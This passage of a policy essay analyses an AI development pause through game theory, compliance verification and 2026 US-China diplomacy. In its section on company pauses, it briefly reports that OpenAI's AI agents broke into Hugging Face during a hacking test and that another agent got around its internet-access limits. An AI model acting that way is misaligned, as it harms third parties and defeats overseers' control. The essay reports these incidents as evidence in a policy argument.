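*Mitigating pause failures* describes national pauses as a prisoner's dilemma. If the other country slows, a country scores 5 by racing and 3 by slowing; if the other races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. In a single round, each country therefore does better by racing, even though both would be better off if both slowed than if both raced.

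The countries can do better if they play repeatedly. Suppose each slows as long as the other does, and races forever once it sees the other cheat. Let *w* be the weight a country gives to each round relative to the one before. Slowing forever is worth 3 / (1 − *w*). Cheating gives 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*) in total. Slowing is at least as good as cheating when *w* is 0.5 or more.

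That result assumes the other country always notices cheating after one round. If it notices with probability *d* in each round, and the cheater keeps cheating until caught, the required weight rises to 1 / (1 + *d*). With a 50 percent chance of detection, *w* must be at least 0.67, and with a 25 percent chance, at least 0.8. Better inspection can therefore sustain an agreement between less patient governments.

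For repeated play to deter cheating, the victim must also be able to respond. If a single round of cheating could produce a superintelligence that settled the contest, the victim would resume racing too late. Even if cheating were not decisive, a country that had stopped building data centers would need about two years to open a new one.

An assurance game is another name for Carlsmith's stag hunt. Racing alone is worth less than slowing together, because winning is little use if the winner loses control of its AI. If slowing together is worth 5, racing alone 3, racing together 1 and slowing alone 0, and the other country slows with probability *p*, then slowing is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Slowing is better when *p* is above one third. The United States could then rationally slow down without a treaty, but only if it had good reason to expect China to do the same.

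Even committed campaigners do not claim to be confident of a treaty. David Gould of PauseAI Australia originally put the chance at about 15 percent and has since raised his estimate, though to "nowhere near 50%". His estimates cover whether a treaty will happen at all, and the chance that China would respond to an American slowdown could be higher or lower.

If every race ends in catastrophe, a country that slows down alone is no worse off than if it had raced. Any chance that China will respond by slowing too then makes slowing worthwhile.

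### Whether it matters who builds superintelligence

The three games differ partly in how much a country loses when only its rival races. People who want a halt almost regardless of the consequences tend to think this loss is small.

Pause advocates' best argument is that the builder's nationality would not matter if nobody could control the AI system. An article in Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion about systems that people can control. It argues that being first would bring only a temporary advantage, because the AI race has no finish line and weapons developed in one country have usually spread quickly to others able to make them. But if AI spreads that easily, a treaty between two countries would soon need to cover many others.

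The opposing argument is strongest if controlling superintelligence is difficult but possible. A government that controlled the first superintelligence might gain military and economic dominance that the rest of the world could never reverse. Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander argues that people who take superintelligence seriously have more reason than others to keep it away from dictators.

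Carlsmith's invented extinction risks can show how much depends on this dispute. They are 50 percent if the United States builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if China does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Outcomes have the same values as before, with *c* the value of a Chinese-led world. The example also assumes that the United States wins if both race, because it is ahead, and that China wins if only the United States slows.

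If China slows, the United States gains 0.9 × (1 + *c*)/2 − 0.5 by slowing too. If China races, the United States loses 0.5 − 0.4*c* by slowing. The middle column of the table shows how likely China must be to slow for the expected gain to equal the expected loss. The last column repeats the calculation with a 99 percent risk of extinction whichever country builds superintelligence first.

| Value of a Chinese-led world (*c*) | Probability needed, 50 and 60 percent risk | Probability needed, 99 percent risk |
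|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 37% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 20% | Any chance |

At Carlsmith's risk levels, whether a person favors slowing down can depend on their view of a Chinese-led world. If the risk is 99 percent, that view hardly matters, and even someone who strongly dislikes the Chinese government should favor slowing down for a small chance that China would do the same. Much of the disagreement between pause advocates and their critics is therefore about whether the winner of the race could control its AI, even when they argue about China.

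The table equates slowing with losing the race, so it overstates what the United States would lose from a short halt. By the earlier estimates, a one-year freeze would shorten the American lead in models by about two to four months and leave the United States ahead, so it would require less confidence in China than the middle column shows. The table's assumption is more accurate for a halt with no end date.

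### How an American limit could lead to a Chinese one

The case for a domestic limit depends on how it affects China's choice. In the assurance game, China slows if it becomes confident enough that the United States will too. A law that makes American companies give up a year of growth is more convincing than a speech. Other governments could also take it as a sign that the country with the most to gain from AI considers it too dangerous to rush.

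But Chinese officials would have to read the law that way, and they could learn little about how Washington would treat a superintelligence treaty from a moratorium passed because of utility bills and noise. The signal would be clearer if Congress separated the safety measures from the rest and stated what it wanted China to do in return.

A domestic limit would also put in place some of what a treaty needs, because officials would have to define which chips and sites count, register them and train inspectors. *America First* does not endorse an immediate global slowdown but argues that governments should build the tools before they need them. Alexander points out in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that tags reporting a chip's location would help to monitor a pause and would also make smuggling harder. Someone who wants to beat China could support the tags just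 to curb smuggling.

This is the most dependable benefit of a domestic law, but it does not require a halt. Congress could order companies to register their chips and admit inspectors while they continued to build. The registration and inspection system would also need changes before it could serve a treaty, because it would have to satisfy the Chinese government as well as American inspectors.

Some supporters hope that a moratorium would give Washington something to trade. One objection is that Washington can't trade a concession it has already made. This is right if China sees a prisoner's dilemma and the United States has stopped unconditionally. China then races, because it gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. But if the United States will slow only while China does, China slows, because it gets 3 by slowing and 1 by racing. In the assurance game, China slows in response to either policy,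 because slowing together gives it 5 and racing alone gives it 3.

Washington doesn't know how Chinese leaders view the competition, so a conditional offer is safer. Congress could turn a moratorium into such an offer by giving it an early expiry date and promising to renew it only if China adopted a matching limit. The threat to let it expire would be believable because American companies would be eager to build again. The federal bill would be hard to use this way because its halt ends only when Congress passes a list of domestic laws.

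The United States could also bargain with chip exports instead of data centers. One proposal is to tie export controls to the negotiations, so that China would face them only if it refused a joint framework. Chips matter more to China than a pause in American construction does. But supplying them would shrink the American lead, so Washington would need working inspections before it delivered many.

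American restraint could also weaken the claim in Beijing that the United States wants to dominate AI. Alexander suggests that if the United States took safety seriously, people in China who share the concern would have more room to argue for it. Their opponents would find it harder to dismiss safety as an American trick if safety limits were hurting American companies.

Chinese leaders might not see a moratorium as restraint, because a mutual halt would preserve the American advantage in compute. Combined with a ban on chip exports, it could look like an attempt to make that advantage permanent. *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have already warned against "new historical injustices" in AI. The Astral Codex Ten post is more hopeful, arguing that a country losing a race has more to gain from stopping it. China would probably prefer a freeze to falling further behind, but it would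 prefer catching up to either. Chinese leaders would more readily accept an agreement that let China add some compute while the United States added none, but it would be harder to pass in Washington.

### Checking compliance

An agreement of this kind would need inspection because neither government trusts the other. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares such an agreement to the treaties under which Washington and Moscow reduced their nuclear weapons, where each country wanted to check for itself that the other was complying. PauseAI's 2024 proposal lists many possible methods, from energy monitoring to rewards for whistleblowers, which would detect different kinds of cheating.

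| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power monitoring | Large sites under construction or in use | Small sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Inspection of chip factories | How many new chips enter the world | Chips made before the agreement |
| Chip registration and location tracking | Where registered chips are | Unregistered chips and tampering |
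| Site inspection | The number of chips and, with enough access, their use | Sites that a government has not declared |
| Whistleblowers and financial records | Secret projects | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

Inspectors could count new advanced chips at the source because so few companies make them. Older chips are a larger problem, because neither government could easily prove that it had declared them all, including any smuggled in.

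A rough calculation shows why power monitoring would not be enough. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would reach PauseAI's limit of 10^25 operations in about three days, and a site with 1,000 chips would reach it in about nine and a half months. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, the smaller site would use only two megawatts, which is easy to hide among factories and offices. An agreement that relied on power use would catch a site the size of Abilene but could miss a small one that trained for months.

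Models at that limit would be far behind the frontier of 2026, but better algorithms would make them more capable each year. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would match the leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. MIRI's paper on algorithmic progress gives faster rates, a factor of 16 to 60 a year, which would shorten the first time to 7 to 10 months and the second to 13 to 20 months.

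All these rates come from years when large companies were racing and using ever more chips. Progress would probably slow if most of their research stopped, which is why MIRI's agreement would restrict research as well as training. But research is the hardest activity to monitor, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large building. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret projects would be frightening. He guesses a large coalition could use controls on compute to prevent a disaster for at least a few years, but doubts it could maintain those controls for decades.

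The promise to keep existing AI services makes inspection harder. If data centers had to shut down, an inspector would only need to confirm they were off. Under the MIRI and PauseAI proposals, many would keep running, and Scher acknowledges that benign and dangerous activity would be hard to tell apart. Chips that report their own use could help, but no two rival governments have relied on them to verify compliance with an agreement.

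Carlsmith identifies another problem with ending a pause. Before developers could resume, an international body would have to judge whether their next model was safe, and it might need to see their most valuable methods. If Chinese officials worked for that body, American companies would expect those methods to reach China, where a secret project could use them. Governments could avoid this by agreeing to a halt with no procedure for resuming, but fewer would sign.

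Skeptics doubt that any of these methods would be enough. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that no sensible leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools in the hope that others would punish an attacker, since cyberattacks are already common. A treaty could let governments keep the tools they have, but it would stop them from building better ones, which would matter to a country under constant attack. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, treats the inability to verify frontier capabilities as the fatal flaw in a pause and proposes controls on the most dangerous uses of AI instead. Such controls would do little about a system that was dangerous before anyone chose to use it.

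Detection would also have to lead to a penalty. PauseAI would begin with economic sanctions but accepts in *Mitigating pause failures* that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases. Carlsmith mentions that countries could build approved data centers in places open to attack, so that each could destroy the other's if the agreement collapsed. Military action between two nuclear powers could cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement was supposed to prevent.

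Phasing in the limits could reduce these risks. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* points out that American and Russian nuclear treaties began with limits and added verified reductions later, and that the most recent one gave both countries seven years to meet its main limits. An AI agreement could start with the construction of very large data centers, which satellites can already observe. The two governments could then exchange chip registers and admit inspectors to a few sites, and limit training only after the inspections had worked. If China refused the inspectors, the United States would have lost only the construction it had postponed by then.

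## Laboratories, Washington and Beijing in 2026

A phased agreement can begin only if one side holds back and the other follows. AI companies held back several times in 2026, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in the autumn. OpenAI copied one of Anthropic's safety measures, and the two governments agreed to keep talking, but no company or government publicly promised to slow down in return for the same promise from a rival.

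### What the companies matched

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer do so unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In effect, the company accepted the race objection as a reason not to pause its own work.

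OpenAI paused work after accidents of its own. In July its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August the company announced it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September another agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would stop other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

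These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop valuable work during a race without a law or treaty. OpenAI stopped to repair its own systems and planned to resume once it had better safeguards, whatever its rivals did, so the pauses provide little evidence about reciprocity.

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety research could keep up. He set out three steps, and Anthropic took the first by itself, according to OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, a South Korean account of the dispute. The company promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of its staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should control its pace and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed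 support.

The exchange over evaluators resembles the first round of Osgood's procedure for trading concessions. The companies give up little, since they can keep training at full speed while the evaluators watch. The exchange could become more useful if the companies later agreed to slow down, because evaluators inside each laboratory could confirm that it had cut back. But neither Anthropic's first step nor Altman's promise about evaluators limits how fast a company improves its models, and Musk promised nothing specific.

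Three days after the essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had held back one of its models. Such a delay can prevent a dangerous release, but it does not stop other companies from advancing. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who once advertised that America must win the "AI War", published his own essay on 22 November. VOA reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He urged researchers to leave the "default path" but did not commit Meta to a slower one.

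### Amodei's terms for China

OhmyNews reports that Amodei's proposal would let the United States slow down only by as much as it leads China, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could otherwise move ahead. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), he did not want China to speed up while the United States slowed down.

This is Carlsmith's idea of burning a lead. Amodei did not propose a one-year freeze on new chips, but his rule would allow one, since by the earlier estimates the freeze would use up only part of the American lead. The rule would not allow a halt with no end date, like the one in the federal bill.

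To preserve the lead, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers, and act against unauthorized distillation. OhmyNews notes that Altman and Musk endorsed slower progress but not these measures.

The controls in his plan are hard to combine with the cooperation it calls for. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, quotes Amodei as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The controls would give American companies more time, but they would also give Beijing a reason to treat the whole proposal as an attempt to keep China behind. The state-run newspaper Global Times did so the next day, in an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

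### Beijing's reply

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a reporter's question about the calls to slow down and the claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called instead for open and inclusive development.

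Guo gave a fuller answer the next day. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he called AI's speed "incredible" and wanted safeguards strengthened promptly to keep the technology under control. He said China gave equal weight to development and security and mentioned a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and recommends measures against them. But he argued that no country or company could find an effective solution alone and that the United Nations should be the main forum.

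OhmyNews concludes that Beijing objects less to a speed limit than to an American company writing it. That fits Guo's second answer and suggests that Beijing might be more receptive to a proposal from a government or the United Nations. OhmyNews's interpretation is still generous, because Guo did not endorse any speed limit. He wanted rules to prevent misuse and loss of control, which China could adopt while building as many data centers as it wanted.

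Other Chinese officials expressed concern about safety while resisting American pressure. Business Standard reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. On 9 September the Commerce Ministry rejected American accusations of large-scale distillation and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the accusations against Chinese companies. According to OhmyNews, the ministry offered constructive talks on equal terms in the same answer and noted that the two presidents had already agreed to a dialogue between governments.

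China's main proposal for international AI policy is to spread the technology. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies on 12 and 13 September, Xi proposed an initiative on open-source AI and promised that China would help set up a shared community for it, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). Once a developer publishes a model's internal numbers, nobody can recall them, so this policy would make some later limits harder to enforce.

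It also helps Chinese companies find users. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese models processed 56.7 trillion of the 115 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in the week to 6 September. OhmyNews reports that they had been ahead of American models there for 19 weeks. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, but companies gaining customers that quickly have a commercial reason not to stop.

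Asia Times (2026) reports that when news of the planned dialogue came out in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted it because it feared losing the race. They could also see an American moratorium on data center construction as a sign of fear rather than good faith. Chinese leaders may judge American motives differently from newspaper writers, though they control what the state media publish.

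### Chinese experts in Washington

On 29 April, two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, spoke about AI risk at a panel that Senator Sanders held in the US Capitol, about a month after he announced his bill. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue, a professor at Tsinghua University, advises China's State Council and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their role, but it is a hostile source and treats their invitation as part of a Chinese influence campaign.

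Xue called the idea of an AI race between the two countries "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" in which they could cooperate on safety. Researchers could work together on preventing accidents while their countries competed at full speed everywhere else. His remarks show some support within China's policy establishment for joint safety work, but not for a mutual halt.

The two men's government roles worry the Bitcoin Policy Institute, but they also make the men more useful to pause advocates. An adviser to the State Council is in a better position than an outside critic to explain to Chinese leaders why they might want limits. He is also more likely to repeat the government's view, and an American audience can't easily tell when he is doing so.

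Xue told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in 2025 that American chip controls had driven Chinese companies to innovate. CGTN presented his argument as evidence that innovation could outpace computing power. If so, computing power matters less than both supporters and opponents of a moratorium assume.

### Trump's reply and the September summit

The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump rejected the idea. He said America was leading China in AI and he wanted to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins", Business Standard reports. He accepted that the government could put up some guardrails but thought negative forces were exaggerating the problem, according to etnet.

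In his statement, Trump assumed that the race has a winner who controls the result, which pause advocates deny. He also didn't estimate how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later gave a reason to think the country could afford to lose some of it when he said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

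On 24 September, hours before he met Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). The meeting produced two agreements on AI. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, so the dialogue covers ordinary systems too.

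Neither government published a definition of an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why such disclosure matters. If American AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

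Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which did not limit any weapons. The test ban that soon followed came out of years of negotiation. American and Chinese officials have no similar history of negotiating over compute or training, although they now have a forum where they could start.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wanted to keep that forum's role small. He wrote that the dialogue could not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. Pause advocates think an agreement needs inspectors with authority over American laboratories, and that would presumably count as such a scheme.

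### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected that the two governments would next exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. As with Anthropic and OpenAI, the most specific area of agreement was testing, and better tests do not require anyone to build more slowly. But if American and Chinese specialists agreed on how to recognize a dangerous model, their governments could later use the same tests to decide when a conditional pause should begin.

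Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions and AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. The table compares the American and Chinese accounts of both summits.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
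|---|---|---|
| Washington, 24 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The two countries can continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse; AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | People must take part in military decisions, and AI must not be autonomous in major military actions | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

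China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the Chinese account of the first meeting in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xi says the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which reads as a criticism of American chip controls. He does not mention slowing down. Rediff (2026) quotes Xinhua's summary of what Xi told Trump in Shenzhen. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese ministry named no specific limits on military systems. The two governments may have the same understanding of human control, but only the American one has publicly described it as a military rule.

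The idea also has a precedent in November 2024, when Xi agreed with President Biden that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more operations but leaves more undefined. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Satellites cannot show whether an officer checked an AI system's choice of target, so a rival could break the understanding secretly, as Moscow broke the ban on biological weapons.

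Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he supported the principle because commanders under pressure might come to rely on machine recommendations. But the understanding restricts how armed forces use AI and does not limit the power of the AI that companies build, so both countries could follow it while doubling their compute every year. TechRadar reports that Bessent said cooperation on military safeguards would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage.

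During the same trip Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had bad elements and that "we have to be careful". He also opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it, according to VOA. His view had changed little since September. He accepts some oversight, as long as it does not slow American companies or give an international body power over them.

The two presidents may meet again at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The State Department announced in November that Xi would attend, but Beijing had not confirmed the trip when Diario Las Américas' *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* appeared later that month. *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (4 December 2026) describes an American effort to shorten the agenda. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists innovation in AI among the summit's main themes, alongside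 deregulation and abundant energy. Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. A limit on AI development would therefore go against the host's plans.

A year of summits brought no Chinese promise to slow down, which is some evidence for the race objection's third premise, at least while Beijing faces no new pressure or offer. But Washington made no public offer of mutual limits for China to reject. The main American proposal came from a company executive who also wanted tighter chip controls, and the US president rejected it within a day. China's response to actual American restraint therefore remains untested.

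### The charge that China is behind the opposition

Some opponents of a moratorium also argue that Beijing is stirring up resistance to American data centers because it wants the United States to build fewer of them.

The social media company X investigated suspected Chinese influence operations and identified about 200,000 accounts. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* reports that 200 of them, or 0.1 percent, posted in ways that could manipulate the debate about American AI and energy policy. Some wrote about electricity prices, and some shared cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense. Musk, who owns X, has a large financial interest in data centers, but the company's figures hardly support a story of massive interference. They also don't measure how many people read the posts or changed their minds.

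In June, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted two covert networks linked to China that used ChatGPT to produce false content about AI's energy use and technology tariffs. Axios notes that the campaigns failed to catch on.

Industry groups blame China for a much larger flow of posts but admit they can't measure China's share, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. Their examples come from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. A Facebook page named "Indiana Life", with 44,000 followers, is run from Bangladesh and repeatedly attacks data centers in Indiana. A foreign government could be paying for such pages, or their owners could be earning money from a subject that attracts American readers. One post the groups cited, about homes without water near a Meta data center in Georgia, drew on reporting like that in the New York Times.

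The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which campaigns for American leadership in computing, makes the most detailed case. It describes three channels of foreign influence:

1. Chinese and Russian state media publish stories under their own names about American data centers and power bills.
2. Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai, funds a network of nonprofit groups whose positions are close to Beijing's.
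3. Foreign billionaires give money to American advocacy groups, some of which want a moratorium.

In October 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN blamed data centers for a rise in energy prices in several American regions, and the state newspaper China Daily ran a similar article in March 2026. Meanwhile, according to the institute, China paid up to half of the energy costs of its own AI data centers. One can reasonably infer that Beijing would welcome a slower American buildout.

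The evidence about Singham's network concerns only part of the movement. The institute cites a New York Times investigation that found groups in the network had supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an antiwar organization. In January 2026, CodePink published an article that opposed data centers and named two Meta sites. Several congressional committees are looking into the network. When the institute published its report in May, prosecutors had not charged any of the network's groups under the law on foreign agents.

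The billionaires are mostly European, so their donations are not evidence of Beijing's involvement. The institute's clearest example is a 2024 grant of about $1.26 million from the foundation of Hansjörg Wyss, who is Swiss, to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. That group signed the December 2025 letter calling for a national moratorium. The institute also finds it suspicious that Sanders introduced his bill only 107 days after the letter. But advocacy groups often ask Congress for laws, and a senator who agrees with them could introduce a bill without any foreign money being involved.

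The institute also misdates Xue's interview with CGTN, placing it less than three months before he spoke at the Sanders panel. The interview took place in February 2025, fourteen months before the panel.

### What Beijing's wishes show

Beijing did not start the opposition, even if it is trying to encourage it. The institute's first example of Chinese state media criticizing American data centers dates from October 2025, the year after Warrenton's voters removed their council.

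The opposition is also far too widespread for a few hundred accounts to explain. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant who used to work at Twitter, told Axios that an issue on which Greg Abbott and Kathy Hochul agree is "probably not a Chinese psyop". In May, 71 percent of Americans told Gallup they opposed building data centers in their communities. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August put local opposition at 61 percent, up 12 points from its previous survey in February and March. Foreign posts may have contributed to that rise, but so may higher bills, new construction and months of news coverage.

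Elena Schlossberg, an activist in northern Virginia, said she knew the opposition was organic because people all over the country asked her for help. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA compared the allegations to the old corporate complaint about "outside agitators". Both have a stake in the campaign, as the industry groups do in the data centers, but the polls and elections support their view that the opposition is organic.

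Beijing's motives also don't determine whether the movement's arguments are sound. If a data center raises its neighbors' electricity bills, it does so whether or not a Chinese account mentions it. The Bitcoin Policy Institute accepts that concerns about water, energy and the grid are legitimate. Critics can show that a post is false without tracing its author, though voters still have good reason to want to know who pays for a campaign.

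Beijing's wishes are more relevant to the race objection. If Chinese officials are secretly trying to stop American data centers, they probably believe that doing so would help China, which supports the claim that American construction matters to the competition. A covert campaign would also make mutual restraint look less likely, because a government that wanted both countries to slow down would have little reason to secretly slow only one. But 200 accounts are weak evidence of a deliberate strategy. Influence operations often exploit any issue that divides Americans, and the people running these accounts may have given little thought to compute.

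By the same reasoning, Beijing cares a great deal about chips. The institute traces nearly five years of publications in which a research group in Singham's network opposed American chip controls, and Chinese officials have repeatedly attacked the controls. Anyone who judges the Sanders bill by what Beijing wants should therefore count the bill's ban on chip exports in its favor.
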